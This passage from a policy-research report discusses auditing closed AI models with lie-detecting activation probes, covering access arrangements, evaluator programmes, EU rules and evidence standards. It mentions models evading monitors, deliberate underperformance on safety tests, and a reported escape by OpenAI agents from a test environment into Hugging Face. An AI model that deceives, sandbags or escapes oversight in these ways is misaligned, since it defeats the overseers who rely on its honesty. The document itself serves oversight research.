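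Under the normal-distribution formula, at a 1% false-alarm rate, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 catches about 30% of lies, one with 0.92 catches about 37%, and one with 0.98 catches about 72%. An auditor with both access to a hidden layer and plenty of labelled transcripts therefore has a much better monitor than an auditor with only one of the two.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on three kinds of lie that were not in the training data. In the first, a model told a user with harmful intentions that it didn't know something it did know. In the second, it gave such a user a different answer from its usual one. In the third, it claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. By the same formula, the share of lies caught fell from about 83% to about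 4%.

More access sometimes reduced the probe's performance. For the changed answers, the AUROC was highest when the probe had only text and log-probabilities, and it fell modestly as the researchers added hidden layers. With 3,000 training transcripts, this AUROC was 0.49 for the Llama model and 0.47 for the Mistral model, no better than guessing. When the probe could use hidden layers, more training data also tended to reduce its performance on new kinds of lie, usually by 0.015 to 0.028.

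Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra information let the probes specialize in the lies they were trained on. The probes may have partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. Consistent with this, the Llama probe's performance dropped least on lies about self-description, some of which also came from instructions.

### What the results mean for an access request

The results support the argument for direct access when the lies resemble the training cases. Labelled lies from a closed model are scarce, and on average, one layer of activations helped more than having thirty times as many labelled transcripts. For the Mistral model, however, more data could make up for the missing hidden layers.

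But the results also weaken the case for unlimited access. An auditor making this kind of claim could ask for activations from one layer near the output, without the other layers, the gradients or the weights. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's vectors over the whole reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers before the probe used it. A company could do the same before releasing the data, which would hide the length of its activation vectors and the details of individual tokens.

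An auditor worried about a kind of lie that nobody has labelled would do better to collect verified examples of it. More layers or more transcripts of familiar lies would not solve the problem.

The study provides limited evidence about open stand-ins because it didn't test surrogate reading. Its text-only auditor received compressed counts of the tokens in the query and reply. These counts show which words occur but not their order, and a probe with at most 30,000 parameters can't store many facts. An open language model reading the same reply would extract far more information from it. In the hallucination experiments, probes on another model's activations performed nearly as well as probes on the activations of the model that wrote the text. The 0.13 therefore measures the advantage of activations over a crude text-only auditor, and their advantage over a good surrogate could be much smaller.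 The activations may also have contained traces of the system prompt, which wasn't given to the text-only auditor.

The gain from full access also varied across the four models. With only the reply text, the AUROC was 0.78 for the Mistral model and 0.91 for the Gemma model, so full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement calibrated on one model may be wrong for another. An auditor who uses open models to estimate how much access a closed model requires is again inferring from open models to a closed one, with the same uncertainties.

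### What access costs the company

Charnock and colleagues describe risks to trade secrets and security that give companies reasons to refuse deep access. An evaluator with fine-tuning rights and access to safety classifiers would learn how to get around the safeguards, and criminals could use that knowledge if it leaked. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. In the worst case, someone with deep access could steal the weights.

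Access also raises privacy concerns. Goyal and colleagues point out that researchers have extracted training data, which may include personal information, even with ordinary access through an interface. An auditor who runs a probe on real conversations would also see what customers wrote. Auditors can avoid reading customers' conversations by supplying their own texts, but these may be less realistic.

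Access also takes staff time, because employees have to set up the safeguards, supervise the work and answer questions. A long evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They think companies can probably reduce the risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements, supervised reading rooms and one staff member to coordinate the evaluation.

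The risk to the company depends heavily on what the auditor requests. Compressed activations for 500 texts that the auditor wrote would reveal no customer data and very little about the weights. Fine-tuning rights are much riskier. A company that refuses both requests is withholding some access that it could grant at little risk.

### Arrangements between text-only and full access

An auditor can test claims about a model's internals without receiving a copy of the model. Four arrangements are possible, and each requires the auditor to trust the company about something.

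| Arrangement | What the auditor gets | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs the auditor's frozen probe | One score per text | The score, and the text, layer and model version behind it |
| Activation interface | Vectors from agreed layers for texts the auditor sends | That the vectors come from those texts and from the model customers use |
| Isolated or on-site environment | The chance to run its own code on the model, possibly with gradients and steering | That the model loaded there is the one in use, and that the company doesn't hold back unwelcome results |
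| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools, records and conversations with staff over weeks or months | That the company shows them everything relevant |

In the first arrangement, the auditor fixes the probe and the threshold in advance and sends them to the company with a set of texts. The company shares no activations. But a dishonest company could score a harmless text and report that number instead. In the manipulation task, the AUROC was at chance with only the model's yes-or-no answer and averaged about 0.58 with its raw score. A probe's score is also a single number, so it would probably offer little protection against substitution. Sending some texts twice would catch careless fabrication, but a company that always substituted the same harmless text would pass. The company would also have the probe and could train its model to evade it.

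An activation interface returns the vectors themselves, and the auditor can keep the probe secret. The auditor has reason to ask for a second layer, because lie detection got nearly all its benefit from the layer nearest the output, while in the manipulation task the layer nearest the input made substitutions easier to detect. An auditor who receives only a late layer has the vectors the lie probe needs but is less able to check that they belong to the right text.

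That check has limits. The detectors in Goyal and colleagues' experiment learned from about 1,050 other classifiers with the same design as the ones they were tested on, and nobody has such a collection for frontier language models. The dishonest developer in the experiment always reported a real response from the right model. The experiment didn't test whether the check would catch a company that connected the interface to a better-behaved version of the model or invented the activations. An auditor could compare replies from the interface with replies from the public product, but the filters and hidden prompts around the product would make the comparison less reliable.

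In an isolated environment, auditors run their own code on the company's machines and take away only results that the company has cleared. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when auditors can run any process they like on a model but can't copy its parameters. Because the auditors compute the scores themselves, they don't have to trust the company's calculations, though they still have to trust that the right weights are loaded. Secure enclaves, protected areas of hardware that keep each party's material hidden from the other, could let auditors do this work remotely. According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

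Embedded evaluators can check the company's statements against its logs and its employees' accounts, which makes a consistent deception harder, though not impossible, to maintain. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits and consider the top two infeasible with current technology and organizations. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The public has to trust the evaluators because much of their evidence will stay confidential.

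### What companies had granted by December 2026

Evaluators already had more than public access to closed models in early 2026. The developers participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave the nonprofit, which evaluates frontier AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. The developers approved which non-public information METR could publish.

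METR had narrower terms when it investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices in August. They worked on seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to accept OpenAI's redactions of non-public information. Researchers on such terms can study what the agents did and wrote, but they can't run an experiment like the one on o3, because that requires the model to continue from an edited version of its reasoning.

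In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The two companies have put this into practice differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators on the lowest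 of Anthropic's three tiers do narrower work and need the company's approval to publish.

If Anthropic's own risk assessors use activations, METR's team presumably can too. But the architecture exclusion could prevent this, because the length of an uncompressed activation vector reveals the model's width and the number of available layers reveals its depth. The parties would need to agree on whether a probe falls under the exclusion. Sharing compressed vectors and giving each layer's position as a relative depth, such as "97% of the way through", might avoid the problem.

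OpenAI started a month later with narrower terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control. According to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will be able to sample from checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from during training. The two organizations also plan a test of OpenAI's monitors.
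- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models during training.

Goodfire's task comes closest to the work that a transferred probe requires. However, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to the OpenAI description quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability. A regulator who wants independent evidence about a closed model's activations cannot assume this assessment will provide it.

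Mowshowitz also argues that the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's promise. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes, can't read the company's internal chat and can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

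The terms on publication matter as much as those on access. Apollo Research says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its findings. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. Readers of the eventual reports may therefore get a conclusion about a closed model without the data to check it.

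### The European Code of Practice

All these arrangements are voluntary. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models sets out expectations for developers of the most capable models. Apollo Research cites the Code's Appendix 3.4 as describing adequate access for a company's own evaluators, which includes the chain of thought and, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and the raw scores behind each token. For outside evaluators, Apollo wants governments to issue guidelines on what counts as "state of the art" access under Appendix 3.5.

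The Code calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't say what that means in practice. They match the three standards the Code allows to their own access levels: "best practice" to black-box access, "the state of the art" to grey-box access, and "more innovative" processes to white-box access. They suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access for step changes in capability or when a release decision depends on the result.

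Apollo Research draws the line differently and wants "state of the art" to include both intermediate activations and fine-tuning, though Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. On either reading, an auditor with a lie probe could argue for seeing some activations, because Charnock and colleagues include a limited view of them in grey-box access. The disagreement matters more for an auditor who wants to steer a model to suppress its evaluation awareness, or fine-tune it to find hidden abilities. Until regulators issue guidelines of the kind Apollo Research proposes, that auditor will have to negotiate with each company separately.

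## Setting the standard of evidence for a transferred probe

No agreed standard specifies how much evidence a transferred probe needs before a regulator can rely on it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sketches arguments that a model is not scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). It acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what evidence would validate the assumptions behind those arguments. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) compared four families of methods for studying models, including probing, against the criteria of falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and found that none met all three.

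The closest published standards cover whole audits, general safety arguments, and comparisons between a new model and an older one. Parts of each apply to a transferred probe.

### Assurance levels for whole audits

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company can provide.

| Level | Typical length | What it means for a probe |
|---|---|---|
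| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Text, raw chain of thought and log-probabilities, so a transferred probe cannot run |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to internals, and a check that the audited model is the one in use |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access and extensive interpretability research |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verification designed to detect deliberate deception by the company |

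Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

These levels mainly describe how far auditors have to rely on the company's word. They don't set a minimum catch rate or specify how to test a detector, so an AAL-3 audit could include a probe that misses 95% of lies.

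Two of the proposal's general requirements do apply to probes. Auditors should be able to choose their own measures and criteria, and a finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can change a system's behaviour without changing the model, for example by adding a tool or rewriting the system prompt. A new system prompt also changes the model's activations, so it could shift a probe's scores even if the weights stay the same.

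### Safety cases and what a probe can add

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that a model lacked the abilities it would need for scheming. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers concluded that the evidence did not yet justify the strong form of this claim. The model might have underperformed on purpose, in which case its test results show only a lower limit on its abilities. The reviewers thought the model's failures on some tests were evidence that it lacked component skills, but not decisive evidence that it couldn't scheme in real use.

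The reviewers also noted that the safety case did not use interpretability to examine the model's internal states. A probe could help fill that gap, but only if the auditor knew how often the probe failed to detect its target.

A probe can also lead an auditor to claim too much. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) tracked models through training and found that researchers could read a property from a direction in the activations well before that direction had much effect on behaviour. It warns against using a probe's accuracy alone to support claims in a safety case about what controls the model. An auditor who only wants to detect lies can avoid this mistake by claiming that the probe's score tends to be higher on lies, not that the direction makes the model lie.

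Researchers often blur this distinction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 186 claims in 50 papers and compared what each method could establish with what the wording implied. The papers commonly described probing results, which show only an association, with verbs that suggest a cause. Some of these verbs may be conventional in the field, but a regulator might take them literally.

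Good evidence about a model's internals doesn't guarantee a good monitor, so researchers still have to measure the monitor's performance. In a case study in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a security monitor performed poorly even though the researchers had evidence that the model represented the relevant information and that this information influenced its behaviour.

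*Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from the finding to the claim. Anyone with the hardware can repeat a probe experiment on open models. A claim about a closed model that rests on that experiment alone may be true, but it is still fragile because the experiment didn't test the closed model.

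### The European rule on reference models

The European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a company omit some work on a new model, including independent external evaluation, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The company makes this comparison separately for each major risk, such as loss of control.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models. It assumes the same about another developer's model only if the company has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, "including the model parameters".

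The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The company doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- Its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

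The wording varies between published copies. The PDF dated 10 July 2025 also lists architectural details among the relevant differences, while the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities. Anyone relying on the rule should check which text applies.

The company also has to leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty, such as missing information about the reference model. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it omitted.

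Most open-model proxies would not satisfy this rule. The closed target is usually more capable than the open surrogate, so its benchmark scores would be too high. An open model's weights are public, but its training data and past test results may not be. Most importantly, the company applying the rule can inspect its own new model in full, while an outside auditor can inspect only the surrogate.

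The comparison is somewhat unfair to auditors, because the Code's rule lets a company skip work, whereas an auditor with a surrogate is trying to add evidence. A lower bar makes sense for adding evidence. But an auditor who wants a regulator to accept findings from an open model in place of tests on the closed one is asking for something much closer to the Code's exemption.

The Code's general requirements for evaluations are easier to apply to a probe. They are internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity includes large enough samples, controls for misleading correlations and test data kept out of training. External validity means the results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test, which a company can support by documenting how the test differs from real use. A probe tested only on a chatbot instructed to "Deceive the customer" would have poor external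 validity.

### A graded standard

A workable standard should require more evidence when more depends on the claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers probing most productive as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then test by changing the model's internals. An auditor who only wants to suggest where to look therefore needs much less evidence than one who wants to certify a closed model.

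For claims that influence a decision, the auditor should choose the analysis before seeing the results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows how much a seemingly minor choice can affect the conclusion. Mahale applied an automated method for finding circuits (the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour) to one task in the small model GPT-2, using thousands of combinations of settings taken from published work. He then converted each circuit into a statement for the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Two defensible combinations of settings led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Ignoring differences in circuit size reduced this to 27.1%.

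Probes may well be more stable than circuits, but an auditor with a probe also has to choose a layer, a transfer map, a way to average over tokens and a threshold. If an auditor tries 20 independent versions of a useless probe, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The table gives a possible standard with four grades. The grades and the choice of requirements for each are inferences and don't come from any published standard. The last column shows which individual requirements have a source.

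| Use of the probe result | Minimum evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis about the closed model | Replication in several open model families, with failures reported | *Understanding AI from the Inside* for using probes to form hypotheses; several families is an inference |
| Supporting evidence | Fidelity measured on the target at the level of the claim | *Surrogate Fidelity* for matching the measure to the claim; making this a minimum is an inference |
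| Claim that carries weight | Target-side validation with a frozen probe, a preset threshold, controls, held-out cases and a named model version, repeated after each update | The Code for controls and held-out cases; Michaelov and colleagues for the version; Brundage and colleagues for findings that lapse; the frozen probe and threshold are an inference supported by Mahale |
| Claim of absence | Everything in the row above, plus a known catch rate for each kind of case the claim covers | Inference |

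Sadeghi and Becker's results are enough for the first grade. Their truthfulness probes transferred between three model families, so an auditor could reasonably suspect that a closed model also has a direction that separates true answers from false ones.

For the second grade, the auditor needs some data from the target. According to *Surrogate Fidelity*, a good measure of fidelity should be specific to the dataset and claim, distinguish better surrogates from worse ones, and need no more access to the target than the claim requires. If the claim is that a converted probe ranks the closed model's lies above its honest answers, a couple of hundred labelled replies would be a useful first check.

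A claim carries weight if a regulator might decide differently without it. Target-side validation means testing the probe on the closed model itself, using cases whose true labels are known. "Frozen" means the auditor fixes the probe, map, layer and averaging method before scoring those cases. The auditor can still choose the threshold using conversations from the target that don't appear in the final test.

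Retesting after every update could be expensive, so the auditor might start by running the probe on a fixed set of a few hundred texts. If the scores have clearly changed, the old error rates no longer apply and the auditor needs to repeat the full test. If the scores are stable, a smaller sample of new conversations may be enough, although the new version could still lie in new ways. A model may also come to evade a monitor, so a good result on one version doesn't guarantee the same on the next.

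### A worked case with 1,200 alarms

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate how often a closed airline agent makes false statements about refunds while knowing the rules. The company runs the auditor's converted probe on 100,000 of the agent's runs, and the probe flags 1,200 of them, or 1.2%.

This is not the share of runs that contain a lie, because the probe misses some lies and flags some honest runs. Specificity is the share of honest runs that the probe doesn't flag, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The share flagged is

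flagged = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (catch rate + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If the probe catches 30% of lies and has a specificity of 99%, the true rate of lying is 0.002/0.29, or about 0.7%, so about 690 of the runs contain a lie. The probe catches 207 of them and also raises 993 false alarms, so more than four in five alarms are false.

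If the specificity is 99.5%, the estimated true rate is about 2.4%, more than three times as high. If it is 98.5%, the estimate falls below zero. At that specificity, even an agent that never lied would have set off about 1,500 alarms, 300 more than the auditor observed, and that difference is far too large to be chance. The auditor would have to conclude that the probe's specificity on these runs is not 98.5%.

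| Specificity | Estimate with a 63% catch rate | With 30% | With 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 98.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 98.5% | Below zero | Below zero | Below zero |

The auditor therefore needs to know the specificity very precisely. The number of known-honest runs required for a 95% margin of error m around a false-alarm rate f is roughly

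n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / m²

Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 runs. Specificity could still be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, so the estimate could be below zero or as high as 2.4%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a point takes about 38,000 runs, and the estimate would still range from 0.3% to 1.0%. The auditor will need even more runs if many of them come from the same few templates.

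Measuring the catch rate requires fewer cases. About 320 known lies would measure a catch rate of 30% to within 5 percentage points, and at a specificity of 99%, that uncertainty would keep the estimate between 0.6% and 0.8%. But finding 320 verified lies that nobody asked the agent to tell may be harder than finding 38,000 honest runs.

The 1.2% also has a margin of error of about 0.07 points. This gives a range of about 0.5% to 0.9% for the true rate, even if the auditor knows both of the probe's error rates exactly.

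### Reviewing the alarms by hand

The auditor can avoid the specificity problem if people can reliably identify the real lies among the 1,200 flagged runs. If they confirm 207, the estimate is

207 / (100,000 × 0.30) = 0.69%

This no longer depends on the specificity. It works best for statements reviewers can check, such as what the fare rules say, though they would still have to distinguish lies from mistakes. Reviewers have much less to go on when looking for a plan to mislead that the agent never wrote down.

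The auditor still needs the catch rate, which requires finding lies that the probe missed. In this example, 483 lies remain among the 98,800 unflagged runs, or about 1 in 200. An auditor who reviewed 2,000 of those runs at random would find only about ten lies.

Suppose instead that the reviewers checked every alarm and found no lies. If the catch rate is known and the runs are independent, the highest true rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is roughly

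3 / (number of runs × catch rate)

For 100,000 runs and a catch rate of 30%, the bound is 0.01%. If the catch rate is actually 5%, the bound is six times as high. Under the 0.01% bound, an agent that handles a million similar conversations a year could tell up to 100 lies a year. Even with excellent evidence, the auditor can claim only that lies are rare in conversations like the tested ones, not that the agent never lies.

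*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence* proposes that anyone who makes a claim about overseeing a model through its reasoning attach a short "licensing statement" explaining what the evidence does and doesn't support. The same idea would work for probes. After testing the refund probe on 320 known lies and 38,000 honest runs, the auditor could write:

- Supported: on the named version of the agent, the probe catches 25% to 35% of false statements about refund rules, with false alarms on 0.9% to 1.1% of honest runs.
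- Supported: the company can use the probe to select similar conversations for human review.
- Not supported: the probe detects omissions, works on later versions of the agent, or shows that the agent never lies.

### Why open-model figures cannot fill the gaps

An auditor could easily collect 38,000 honest runs from an open model and measure the probe's specificity there to within a tenth of a point, but this would not establish the probe's specificity on the closed model.

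A very small difference between the models can change the result. Under the normal-distribution simplification, if the closed model's honest replies score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than the open model's, a false-alarm rate of 1% becomes 1.3% and the estimated rate of lying falls below zero. If they score a tenth lower, the false-alarm rate is about 0.76% and the estimate is 1.5%, assuming the catch rate is still 30%. If the scores for lies shift by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, so a high AUROC doesn't rule out this error.

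Transfer can also reduce the catch rate, as in the earlier calculation, where it fell from 63% to 30%. An auditor who kept using 63% would estimate that 0.3% of the agent's runs contain a lie, when the correct estimate is 0.7%.

Testing the probe on more open models can't establish its specificity on the closed model. If the specificity ranged from 98.7% to 99.3% across ten open models, the auditor would learn that it can vary by at least that much, but the closed model's value could still fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

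Open models are still useful for planning the test. If a probe fails on several of them, the auditor can discard it before asking a company for access. The auditor can also use the spread in the probe's error rates across open models to estimate roughly how many runs of the target model to request.

### Whether any probe could pass

One objection is that the standard is too strict for anything to pass. None of the transfer experiments described earlier used a closed frontier model, so none would meet the third grade. If regulators reject all such evidence, they may rely on something worse, such as the company's own assurances.

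But the lower two grades are much easier to reach. The third is also realistic for a narrow claim about false statements that people can check. Collecting a few hundred known lies and 1,500 honest runs would be a modest part of an audit that takes months and costs $1 million.

The precision the auditor needs depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator would intervene if the agent lied in more than 5% of runs. With 1,500 honest runs and a catch rate of 30%, the estimate could be as high as about 2.4%, well below 5%. The auditor would need the other 36,500 runs only if the regulator's limit were much lower, such as 1%. Brundage and colleagues think that lower assurance levels may be appropriate when an error in the audit would do less harm.

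The standard applies to claims, not to every use of a probe. A company can run a monitor and investigate its alarms without a proven catch rate, but it needs one if it wants to treat the absence of alarms as a sign of safety.

For strategic deception, the objection is largely correct, because nobody can measure a catch rate properly without labelled examples, which Smith and colleagues found lacking. Lowering the standard of evidence would not supply those examples. A regulator who has to decide now should look for protections that work even if the model is deceptive, such as requiring a person to approve large refunds.

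### Passing the test with easy cases

The opposite objection is that a developer could pass the test by choosing easy cases. Suppose the probe catches 80% of invented refund rules but only 10% of misleading omissions. If invented rules make up 90% of the test set, the overall catch rate is 73%. If they make up only 30% of the agent's lies in deployment, the catch rate there is 31%. Reporting the 73% could then mislead the regulator, even though the figure is accurate for the test set.

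The choice of honest runs matters too. In the formula for the true rate, a higher catch rate or a lower specificity lowers the estimate. A developer who wanted its agent to look honest would therefore choose lies that are easy to catch and honest runs that often set off false alarms. With a catch rate of 30%, lowering the specificity from 99% to 98.9% would halve the estimated rate of lying. A developer who wanted to sell the probe itself would instead choose honest runs that rarely set off false alarms.

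The auditor should therefore select the cases, ideally starting from a random sample of real conversations. The results should give the rate and the number of cases separately for each kind of lie and each kind of honest conversation. Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit can detect cherry-picked evaluation results, but note that auditors at this level have to assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

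Keeping some cases secret makes it harder for a developer to prepare for the test. The Code helps because companies that sign it agree not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs from external evaluators' tests without express permission. The auditor also has incentives to choose favourable cases, especially if it developed the probe or hopes to be hired again. It could reduce this problem by giving the regulator its analysis plan before testing and letting a second group choose some of the cases.
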